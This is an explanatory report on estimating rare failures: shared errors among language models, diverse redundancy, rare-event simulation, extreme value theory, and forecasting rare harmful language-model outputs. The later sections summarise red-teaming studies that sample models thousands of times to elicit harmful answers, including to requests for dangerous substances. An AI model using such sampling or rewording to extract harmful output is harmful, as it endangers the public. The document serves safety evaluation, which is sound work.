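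If a hospital sends a scan to a doctor whenever two models disagree, only matching errors get through, so the rate at which two wrong models agree matters a great deal. But that rate does not show how often both models are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a single-author preprint, counted joint failures directly. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those. Chen also fitted a statistical model, of the same general type as the Basel Committee's formula for bad-year defaults, to the joint errors of pairs of models. It predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2% of questions.

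Seventeen questions are few, and the 95% interval for the 5.2% runs from 3% to 8%. But Chen's mathematical point does not depend on them: data on pairs cannot determine how often three or more channels fail together. Take two systems, X and Y, each with channels A, B and C and four equally likely situations:

| Situation | Channels that fail in X | Channels that fail in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
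| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both systems, X and Y, each channel fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as two independent channels would. But all three fail together a quarter of the time in X and never in Y.

Question format also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave a set of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. Without options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong, compared with none when options were given. Multiple-choice leaderboards may therefore understate such failures in open-ended work such as drafting a treatment plan.

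Polling more models brings limited gains. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent answers N correlated ones are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are worth 2.6, and no number of answers is worth more than 3.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

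A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, showed mathematically that when models share errors, some error can remain however many voters are added. They also analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Choosing the number of votes required based on how serious each kind of error is, instead of using a simple majority, cut losses by about 13%, even when the calculation treated errors as independent. For example, a clinic might refer a patient when two of five models raise an alarm.

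### Many institutions, one model

Shared errors also matter when different institutions use the models. If every bank uses the same credit model, a borrower wrongly rejected by one bank will be rejected by the next. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Kim and colleagues simulated it in hiring, with 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. The 20% is not an error rate, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable.

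The theory behind the simulation comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan and from Peng and Garg. It predicts that firms sharing an algorithm will collectively hire worse candidates, but that applicants can still gain on average because those the algorithm favours can choose among several offers. The simulation matched both predictions. But firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

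The benefit to applicants does not apply in medicine, because no patient gains when a shared model misses another patient's tumour. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same mistake from the same model. Markets have the added danger of herding, in which similar trading programs sell at the same time and push the price down.

### The human reviewer as a second channel

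Suppose that software that reads scans is wrong once in 1,000 scans, and that a radiologist working alone misses one problem in 20. The rate of uncorrected errors depends on how often the radiologist misses a problem on the scans that the software got wrong. If the two fail independently, that is still one in 20, and one scan in 20,000 has an uncorrected error. If it is half, the rate is one in 2,000, which is ten times higher.

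The miss rate on those scans is likely to be higher for two reasons. Some are hard for people as well as software, and the radiologist may have seen the software's answer and be inclined to accept it, a tendency known as automation bias. Separately written programs avoid the second problem because they run without seeing each other's outputs.

Explanations from the software may not help reviewers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that people were more likely to accept an AI recommendation, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. The explanations made the human-AI teams no more accurate than a simple confidence score did. Bansal and colleagues did not study clinicians, so the finding does not show how much accuracy a radiologist would lose.

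A hospital can measure how often its reviewers miss software errors by mixing known errors into their work. If they catch all of about 30 such errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on their miss rate. This estimate will probably be too low if the planted errors are frequent, because reviewers may check less carefully when errors are rare. At 200 scans a day, software that fails once in 1,000 scans produces an error only every five days. Asking radiologists to record their own reading first would stop the software from influencing it, but hard scans would still be hard for both the radiologists and the software.

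A workflow can also remove the second check if people review only what the first check flags. A pharmacist who reviews only the alerts from a dose checker gives no protection against a dangerous order that the checker passes. Nurses who rely on a sepsis alarm to tell them which patients to examine likewise give no protection when the alarm misses a case.

Grid operators have a similar problem with forecasts. The Texas operator averages several models, which reduces errors peculiar to one of them. But if all the models use the same weather forecast, an error in it affects them all, and control-room staff who check the result against that forecast will find nothing wrong. None of the experiments described here tested control-room staff, so they don't show how often staff catch such errors.

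### How much diverse designs still help

Dependent failures reduce the benefit of a backup without necessarily removing it. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that voting brought considerable gains even in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and that some aircraft and railway systems with diverse software have been very reliable in long use. Three experiments give average failure rates for single programs and for groups of three that vote:

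| Experiment | Single program | Three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 per million | 40 per million | About 17 times |
| NASA-led experiment | 6,000 per million | 200 per million | 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 per million | 131 per million | About 3 times |

If the programs had failed independently, Knight and Leveson's groups would have failed only about once per million cases, a more than 600-fold improvement. Averages also hide large differences between groups. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 11,844 of them never failed. The remaining groups must have averaged about 416 failures per million, slightly more than a typical single program. A developer would need a very long test to find out which kind of group they had.

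Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. Chen found a similar advantage for mixing models of about equal quality, which scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than repeated answers from the best model. Adding weaker models usually made the vote worse than its best member. These results support choosing different models of similar quality, but the gains are far too small to justify multiplying the models' failure rates as if they failed independently.

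Burns and Littlewood describe another way to get a number for a pair of channels, based on earlier work by Littlewood and Rushby. One channel is complex and has a known failure rate. The other is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, and engineers estimate the probability that it does. To be cautious, they assume that a faulty backup fails whenever the main channel does. The combined probability of failure is then at most

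P(main channel fails on a demand) × P(backup contains a fault)

If the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup contains a fault is fixed before any demand arrives. The estimates may still be linked, since an assessor who misunderstands the application could be too optimistic about both channels. The limit is also an average over two possibilities: a 99% chance that the backup always works and a 1% chance that, in the worst case, it fails whenever the main channel does.

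The Sizewell B reactor backs up its software protection system with a second system, and a hospital could similarly back up an AI prescriber with a fixed dose ceiling. The ceiling may well be free of faults, but it stops only doses above the limit, so the hospital would need another safeguard against doses that are too low and prescriptions for the wrong drug.

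## Simulations that search for rare failures

Testing a system under ordinary conditions means waiting for rare failures to occur by chance. In a simulator, testers can make dangerous situations occur more often. Rare-event simulation steers runs towards failures and then corrects the estimated failure rate for that steering, which can reduce the number of runs needed from millions to a few thousand. The correction works only if the steered runs cover every important way the system can fail, and the estimate applies to the real system only if the simulator resembles it.

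### The cost of plain simulation

Plain simulation, which statisticians call Monte Carlo simulation, draws situations as often as they occur in real use and counts the failures. If each run fails with a small probability p and the tester makes n independent runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative error ≈ 1/√(n × p)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires enough runs to see about 100 failures, which means about 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million event. The rule of three needs only three million runs without a failure, because it sets an upper limit of one in a million on the rate instead of estimating the rate itself. For a one-in-a-billion event, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that a 10% error requires about 100 billion runs.

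If one run takes a second, 100 million runs take a single processor more than three years. A thousand processors could finish in a little over a day, so plain simulation is practical for some one-in-a-million events. For a one-in-a-billion event, the same thousand processors would need three years, and the runs would have to be repeated after every software update.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights each run to undo the alteration:

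estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the situation in run i, and f is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. P is the situation's probability in real use and Q is its probability in the altered simulation. The weight P/Q is the likelihood ratio. If the altered simulation produces a situation 1,000 times as often as it occurs in real use, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

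Take a hospital whose power fails only if the mains, the generator and the battery are all out at once. Each is out 1% of the time, independently of the others, so the true probability is one in a million. A tester alters the simulation so that each is out half the time. All three are then out in one run in eight, and each of those runs has a weight of

(0.01/0.5)³ = 8/1,000,000

One-eighth of that is one in a million, the right answer. About 700 runs give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain simulation needs 100 million runs for the same error.

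Adding a switch that connects all three sources to the wards and fails once in 100,000 demands raises the true failure probability to 11 in a million. If the tester overlooks the switch and leaves its failure rate unaltered, 700 runs have a 99.3% chance of containing no switch failure. In that case the estimate will still be about one in a million, 11 times too low, and its calculated error will still be about 10%. Occasionally the switch will fail in a run where all three sources work. That run has a weight of nearly 8, about a million times the weight of the other failures, and it pushes the estimate to about one in 90. The method is correct on average only because a few very large overestimates balance many underestimates.

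According to Yang and colleagues, the altered distribution should ideally make every path to failure more likely by the same factor. Testers can check whether the weights of the sampled failures are similar, but this check gives no information about paths the simulation never sampled.

A partial remedy is to draw some runs from normal operation and the rest from the altered distribution, which DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* calls a defensive mixture. If half the runs are normal, no weight can exceed 2. This limit makes little difference for three power sources, but with 20 components altered in the same way, the largest weight would exceed 800,000 without it. The mixture doesn't solve the problem of the switch, because 350 normal runs are still very unlikely to include a one-in-100,000 failure. DNV, an assurance company, tried the approach on simulations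 of a car braking behind another and a drone holding its height, and reports tighter upper limits on the failure rate than plain simulation gave.

### Splitting

Splitting, also called subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common stages. For a blackout, each stage might be a larger loss of power than the last. The tester starts 1,000 runs and keeps those that reach the first stage, say 100 of them. The simulator makes ten copies of each and continues them with fresh random numbers, giving 1,000 new runs for the second stage. The tester repeats this until some runs reach the blackout, then multiplies the fractions that passed each stage to estimate the blackout's probability.

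With six stages, each passed with probability 0.1, the result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/1,000,000

The squared relative error at one stage is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the six stage estimates are independent, their squared errors add up, so the relative error of the product is

√(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23%

Plain simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same error, whereas splitting uses 6,000.

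The assumption of independence is optimistic, because copies of one survivor share their whole history up to the split. If this made the 1,000 runs at each of the last five stages only as informative as 250 independent runs, the error would be about 43%, and reporting 23% would be overconfident. Plain simulation would still need over five million runs to match the 43% error. Repeating the whole procedure several times with new random numbers gives a more realistic measure of the spread.

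Splitting also requires a score for how close a run is to failure, such as the power lost so far or the distance between two aircraft. Yang and colleagues point out that many failures of AI agents have no natural score; for example, an agent either deletes important data or does not. The ideal score would be the probability of eventually failing from the current point, but calculating it at the start of the run would already give the failure probability that the simulation is meant to estimate.

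With a poor score, splitting can miss failures. If a protection fault can black out a whole region at once, some runs will jump straight from normal operation to failure. Splitting abandons runs that still look normal after the first stage, so such a jump can appear only in the first 1,000 runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Developers often want to know how a system is most likely to fail so that they can fix it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. At each step it chooses the random disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or another pilot's actions, and spends more runs on choices that have scored well. The search can work by controlling only the simulator's random number generator,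 so testers don't need access to the system's internal workings.

Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. The failure they searched for was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The paper's scoring rule adds the logarithm of each step's probability and gives an infinite penalty to any run that ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run gets the best score.

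Likelihood matters because a search for any failure will usually find a useless one. As Lee and colleagues note, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for you to avoid it. Similarly, a search for any failure of an insulin pump might find a patient who eats ten meals in an hour. If the search favors likely failures, it might instead find a missed meal combined with a slightly faulty sensor, which the manufacturer can do something about.

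The probability of the most likely failure is a poor guide to the total failure rate. A controller might have one failure path with a probability of one in a billion and a million others with a probability of one in 100 billion each. A search for the most likely failure should find the first path. But the others add up to one failure in 100,000 runs, so fixing the first would lower the failure rate by only about 0.01%. The probability of the path that the search finds is a lower limit on the failure rate, but a safety case needs an upper limit.

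A search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the probability of failure. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) warns that neither stress testing nor estimates of failure probability guarantee a system's performance, because they may not cover every scenario. Adaptive stress testing is better judged by the failures it finds. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) used it on software that predicts an aircraft's path, and it found more failures, and more likely ones, than the comparison methods did. Lee and colleagues also adapted the search to find cases in which a new system fails and an older one does not, which would help a hospital decide whether to install an update. Failures found this way can also be used to choose where to concentrate the runs in importance sampling.

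### Cascades and contingency screening on power grids

A grid with 2,000 lines can lose one line in 2,000 ways, two lines in about two million ways and three in about 1.3 billion. If each simulation takes a second, one processor needs 33 minutes for the single losses, 23 days for the pairs and 42 years for the triples. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that NERC requires an assessment of real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes. These assessments typically cover all single losses but only the double losses that engineers consider credible.

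*The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes* (2017) notes that plain simulation of cascading blackouts may be impractical because blackouts are rare and grids are huge. It suggests importance sampling and splitting instead. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (2016) uses sequential importance sampling, which alters the probabilities at each step of the cascade.

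Suppose that after a first outage, a blackout requires six more lines to trip in turn, each with a probability of one in ten. The first outage then leads to a blackout one time in a million. If the simulator raises each probability to one in two, one run in 64 ends in a blackout, and each of those runs has a weight of 0.2⁶, or 64 in a million. About 6,300 runs give a relative error of 10%, far fewer than the original probabilities would require. In a real grid, each trip shifts power to other lines and changes their chances of tripping, so the simulator has to recalculate the flows and the weight at every step. The model must also describe what happens when the grid breaks into separate islands. Grids have broken up this way in large blackouts, and operators sometimes split a grid deliberately to stop a blackout from spreading.

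**Learned screening models.** A neural network can predict in a fraction of a second whether a contingency is dangerous, so the full simulator only has to check the cases the network flags. Cassiadoro and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describe two such efforts there: an AI-based tool that helps operators choose corrective actions, and the use of machine learning to select scenarios for detailed study. They don't report miss rates for either.

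A miss rate is hard to establish when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 200 of the two million pairs of line losses lead to a cascade. A model that called every pair safe would be 99.99% accurate but would miss all 200. A much better model might miss 1% of the dangerous pairs and wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones. It would miss two dangerous pairs and send about 20,200 pairs to the full simulator, cutting 23 days of computing to less than six hours. But to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%, testers would need to try it on about 300 dangerous pairs without a miss, and this grid has only 200.

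Engineers could instead run the full simulator on a random sample of the pairs the model classified as safe. If 30,000 of these produced no cascade, the rule of three would put the share of dangerous pairs at no more than one in 10,000. The model could still have missed up to 198 dangerous pairs, as many as it found.

The missed cases may also be the unusual ones. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that grid data come mostly from normal operation, with few realistic examples of severe events, and that the grid's layout keeps changing. False alarms can cause further misses, because an operator may switch off the check for a contingency after a false alarm about it.

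**Learned emergency controllers.** The same laboratory was developing a controller that uses reinforcement learning to respond to large disturbances in real time. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe its purpose but give no test results. They found that most AI methods proposed for grids had never been put into use, partly because nobody had properly validated them under adverse conditions. They concluded that AI could assist operators but not replace existing real-time tools.

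If a power-grid controller never failed in simulation, that record would put an upper bound on its failure rate only for the kinds of emergencies simulated. A controller that learns by trial and error can also come to depend on the simulator's mistakes. If simulated generators respond in one second and real ones take three, the controller may learn to rely on the faster response and still pass every test in that simulator. Testing it in a simulator built by another team would help, unless both teams made the same assumption about how fast generators respond.

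### Rare outputs of language models

Because its word choice is partly random, a language model can answer the same question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, two of the models gave harmful answers to 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, those two models gave at least one harmful answer to 74% and 64% of requests. For the model with the best single-answer result, the share of requests answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 18%.

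Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. For most requests, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 plain ones. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

These comparisons are weakest for the rarest outputs. At a true rate of one in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, so the benchmark has a relative error of 100%. Another program judged which answers were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave harmful answers would appear to give them at that rate.

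Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by studying events whose probabilities they could establish separately, such as a chosen word appearing in a short text. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so each run helps measure the chosen word's probability even if the word never appears. The resulting reference probabilities had relative errors of about 1% for the rarest events. The study covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

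The goal was an estimate within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small (a token is a word or part of one), importance sampling needed about 1,100 runs, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Including the time to train its altered distribution, importance sampling reduced total computing time by a factor of about 950.

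The saving was smaller for more complicated events. The table gives results for texts of ten tokens in which three chosen words had to appear in order:

| Probability of the event | Plain runs needed | Weighted runs needed | Plain computing time divided by total time with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
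| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

For the two more common events, training took more computing time than it saved. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest saving fell to a factor of 11, because the altered distribution had to cover more ways for the event to occur. Failures in a hospital or bank would probably take even more forms. A wrong treatment plan can be worded in thousands of ways, and no separate calculation gives its true probability.

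*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change according to a rule that favours unusual text. Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested this one on events they chose themselves. They found that it worked for moderately rare events but recorded none with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

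Researchers can also analyse a model's internal workings to estimate the risk of a failure without finding one. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the research organisation Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. The same assumption of independence failed for separately written programs. The center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

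All these sampling estimates hold the request fixed, but the probability of failure on demand also depends on the mix of real requests. A rare kind of request can account for nearly all the failures, as with the scan reader that failed only on one unusual kind of scan. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. They extended their estimates to new requests by fitting a curve to the highest risks they observed, which relies on further assumptions about the tail.

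### What the simulator leaves out

Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European grid failure that began when a coupler, a switch joining two parts of a substation, opened and separated them. The change in power flows overloaded several lines, and the grid broke into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers knew that a coupler could open, and this counted as a single loss under the N-1 rule. But their study models did not represent the switches inside substations, so the event had zero probability in those models and importance sampling could not have found it.

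He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, warn that simulation can underestimate risk because it replaces both the machine and its surroundings with approximations. They discuss machines such as vehicles and robots, but simulated patients and markets are approximations too. A real patient may stop taking a drug because of side effects that the model ignores. Other firms change their strategies in response to a new trading program, and simulated traders only partly reproduce this.

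If a share e of real demands involves situations that the simulator leaves out, then

real failure rate = (1 − e) × rate in the simulator + e × rate in the omitted situations

If a system fails in one in a million simulated demands, but the simulator omits situations that make up one in 10,000 real demands and the system fails in 20% of those, the real failure rate is about 21 in a million. More runs make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise but don't change the 20 in a million that come from the omitted situations. DNV therefore treats its upper limits as valid only if the simulator is realistic and the mix of operating conditions is right.

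An assessor who knows nothing about how the system behaves in situations the simulator omits must assume it could fail every time. To claim at most one failure in a million demands, the assessor must then show that such situations make up less than one demand in a million. By the rule of three, this takes at least three million records of real demands, all in situations the simulator covers.

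## Extrapolating from the extremes already seen

Operating records include situations that simulators leave out, but few records are long enough to include the worst events. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest events on record to estimate how often even larger ones will occur. It assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the recorded data, an assumption that cannot be confirmed from those data.

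### Losses above a threshold

Averages of many independent observations usually come close to a normal distribution, even if the observations themselves do not. A similar result holds for extremes. If an analyst picks a high threshold u and keeps only the losses above it, the amounts y by which those losses exceed u tend to follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

share of exceedances larger than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

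The scale σ sets the typical size of an exceedance, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Far out in the tail, a loss twice as large is about a thousandth as frequent if ξ is 0.1, a tenth as frequent if ξ is 0.3, and half as frequent if ξ is 1.

Risk managers usually summarise a tail by its value at risk (the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a small probability s) and its expected shortfall (the average loss beyond that point). If losses exceed u on a share F of days, then

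value at risk = u + (σ/ξ) × [(F/s)^ξ − 1]

expected shortfall = (value at risk + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

The second formula works only if ξ is below 1. At 1 or above, the average loss has no finite value.

A trading program might lose more than 2% of its portfolio on 5% of days, with losses beyond 2% that have a scale of 1 percentage point and a shape of 0.3. For the worst day in 1,000, about one every four years, F/s is 0.05/0.001 = 50. Since 50^0.3 is about 3.234, value at risk is 2 + 2.234/0.3, or about 9.45%. Expected shortfall is (9.45 + 1 − 0.6)/0.7, or about 14.1%.

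| Shape | Value at risk, worst day in 100 | Value at risk, worst day in 1,000 | Expected shortfall, worst day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.3 | 4.1% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

A firm with capital worth 10% of the portfolio would survive an average one-in-1,000 day if the shape parameter were 0.1, but not if it were 0.3. Yet both values give almost the same loss for the worst day in 100, the kind of day a few years of data contain.

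### How little a short record reveals

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of an estimated shape ξ as approximately (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. Ten years of trading, or 2,500 days, contain about 125 losses above the 2% threshold. If the estimated shape is 0.3, its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.53. With the scale held at 1, expected shortfall for the worst day in 1,000 could then be from 8% to 32%. Large losses also tend to cluster, which widens the range further.

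Comparing two systems takes even more data. Zhou calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between their shape parameters requires at least 393 exceedances from each system, which would take 31 years of trading for each program. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570 exceedances from each. Lowering the threshold would supply more exceedances, but the generalized Pareto formula holds only for high thresholds.

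Zhou's pilot shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Zhou measured the toxicity of a small language model's answers to 2,000 prompts, with and without noise added to the model's inputs. With 100 exceedances in each condition, noise appeared to raise the shape parameter from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The heavy tail was also an artefact, because the toxicity score could not go above 1 and high scores piled up near that limit. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without a limit, the shape parameter was close to zero.

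### Why bank rules changed their measure

The Basel Committee's formula for loans, described earlier, uses value at risk. For market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets, the committee's newer standard replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%, mainly because value at risk does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. Suppose a program earns a little on most days and loses 40% on one day in 200. Its 99% value at risk shows no loss, because the bad day is rarer than one in 100. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst five days in 200, including the bad day, which is about 8%.

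Value at risk can also make diversification look harmful. If each of two unrelated loans has a 0.8% chance of default, the 99% value at risk of each is zero. A portfolio of both has a 1.6% chance of at least one default, so its value at risk is above zero. The expected shortfall of a combined portfolio is never greater than the sum of the expected shortfalls of its parts. This is one of the properties of a coherent risk measure. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms from language models, cites coherence as a reason to use expected shortfall, and compares models by their average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts.

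Critics object that value at risk and expected shortfall both fail when behaviour changes in a crisis, because banks calculate them from the same record. When many firms sell at once, the distribution fitted to calm years no longer applies. Suppose that in a crisis the trading program loses more than 2% on one day in five instead of one in 20, and the scale doubles. With the shape still at 0.3, value at risk for the worst day in 1,000 rises from 9.4% to 28%, and expected shortfall from 14% to 42%.

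The Basel standard requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a 12-month period of severe stress, chosen from a history that goes back at least to 2007, and to assume that some assets take much longer to sell than others. Supervisors add their own scenarios. This answers the objection about relying on calm years if the next crisis resembles a past one, but it does not help much with a crisis caused by trading programs that did not exist in 2007.

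### Blackouts and the trouble with averages

Large blackouts are far more common than a normal or exponential distribution would predict. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analyses North American records from 1984 to 2002 and finds that the share of blackouts larger than a given size halves when that size doubles, which corresponds to a shape of 1. The paper concludes that large blackouts carry much more of the total risk than small ones.

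*Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) lists similar findings from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In its own European data, however, this kind of power law described only the largest events, which made up 15% of all events when measured by energy not supplied and under 10% when measured by power lost. Those tails contain 104 and 57 events, too few to determine their shape precisely.

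The exact shape value matters because the average is infinite when the shape is 1 or above. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports that fitting a power law to all the data would suggest an infinite average, whereas newer methods that use only the tail clearly indicate a finite one. The paper links blackout sizes to city sizes because, when a grid breaks into islands, the largest city in the failed island mostly determines how much demand goes unserved. It checks this explanation on artificial networks and a model of the German grid.

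Other researchers have questioned the power law itself. In some simulations, cascades either stop almost at once or take down a large part of the grid, with little in between. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) found that the pattern depends on the model's settings, including how much overload lines tolerate and the order in which overloaded lines fail. On a grid where cascades are all-or-nothing, extrapolating from medium-sized blackouts would underestimate the largest ones.

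Suppose blackouts range from 10 to 100,000 megawatts, and blackouts twice as large are half as frequent. Each of the four tenfold size ranges then contributes a quarter of the total loss. Only about one blackout in 1,100 exceeds 10,000 megawatts, so a record of 100 blackouts has a 91% chance of containing none that large. A planner who budgets from that record will probably leave out a quarter of the expected loss.

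The same arithmetic can make a harmful change look like an improvement. A learned controller might halve the number of blackouts below 1,000 megawatts but double the number above 10,000. The total expected loss would stay the same, because the first change removes a quarter of the original loss and the second adds a quarter back. Operators would see the number of blackouts fall by almost half, and several years could pass before one of the additional large blackouts occurred.

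### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast failures at the larger scale, mostly on models made by Anthropic, where many of them worked. They started from the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if the model has never yet failed, because it distinguishes a query with a one-in-100 chance of failure from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

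To make the forecast, the tester estimates p for every test query and converts it to a score, −log(−log p). The tester then plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the tail has the expected form, the points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives the highest score to expect among many more queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means every tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a p of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 a p of 10⁻¹. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that fails a tenth of the time.

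Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten.

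They also forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 queries. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to fail. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but can miss harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether some query would fail more than half the time. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for billions of queries because checking them would have been too expensive.

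### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues replaced the exact-sentence measure with their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, fitted the tail to 30% of them, and predicted the worst case in the other 70% well. This result supports using better risk estimates but hardly tests extrapolation, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and rewordings of the same request could appear in both.

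Forecasts were less accurate on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

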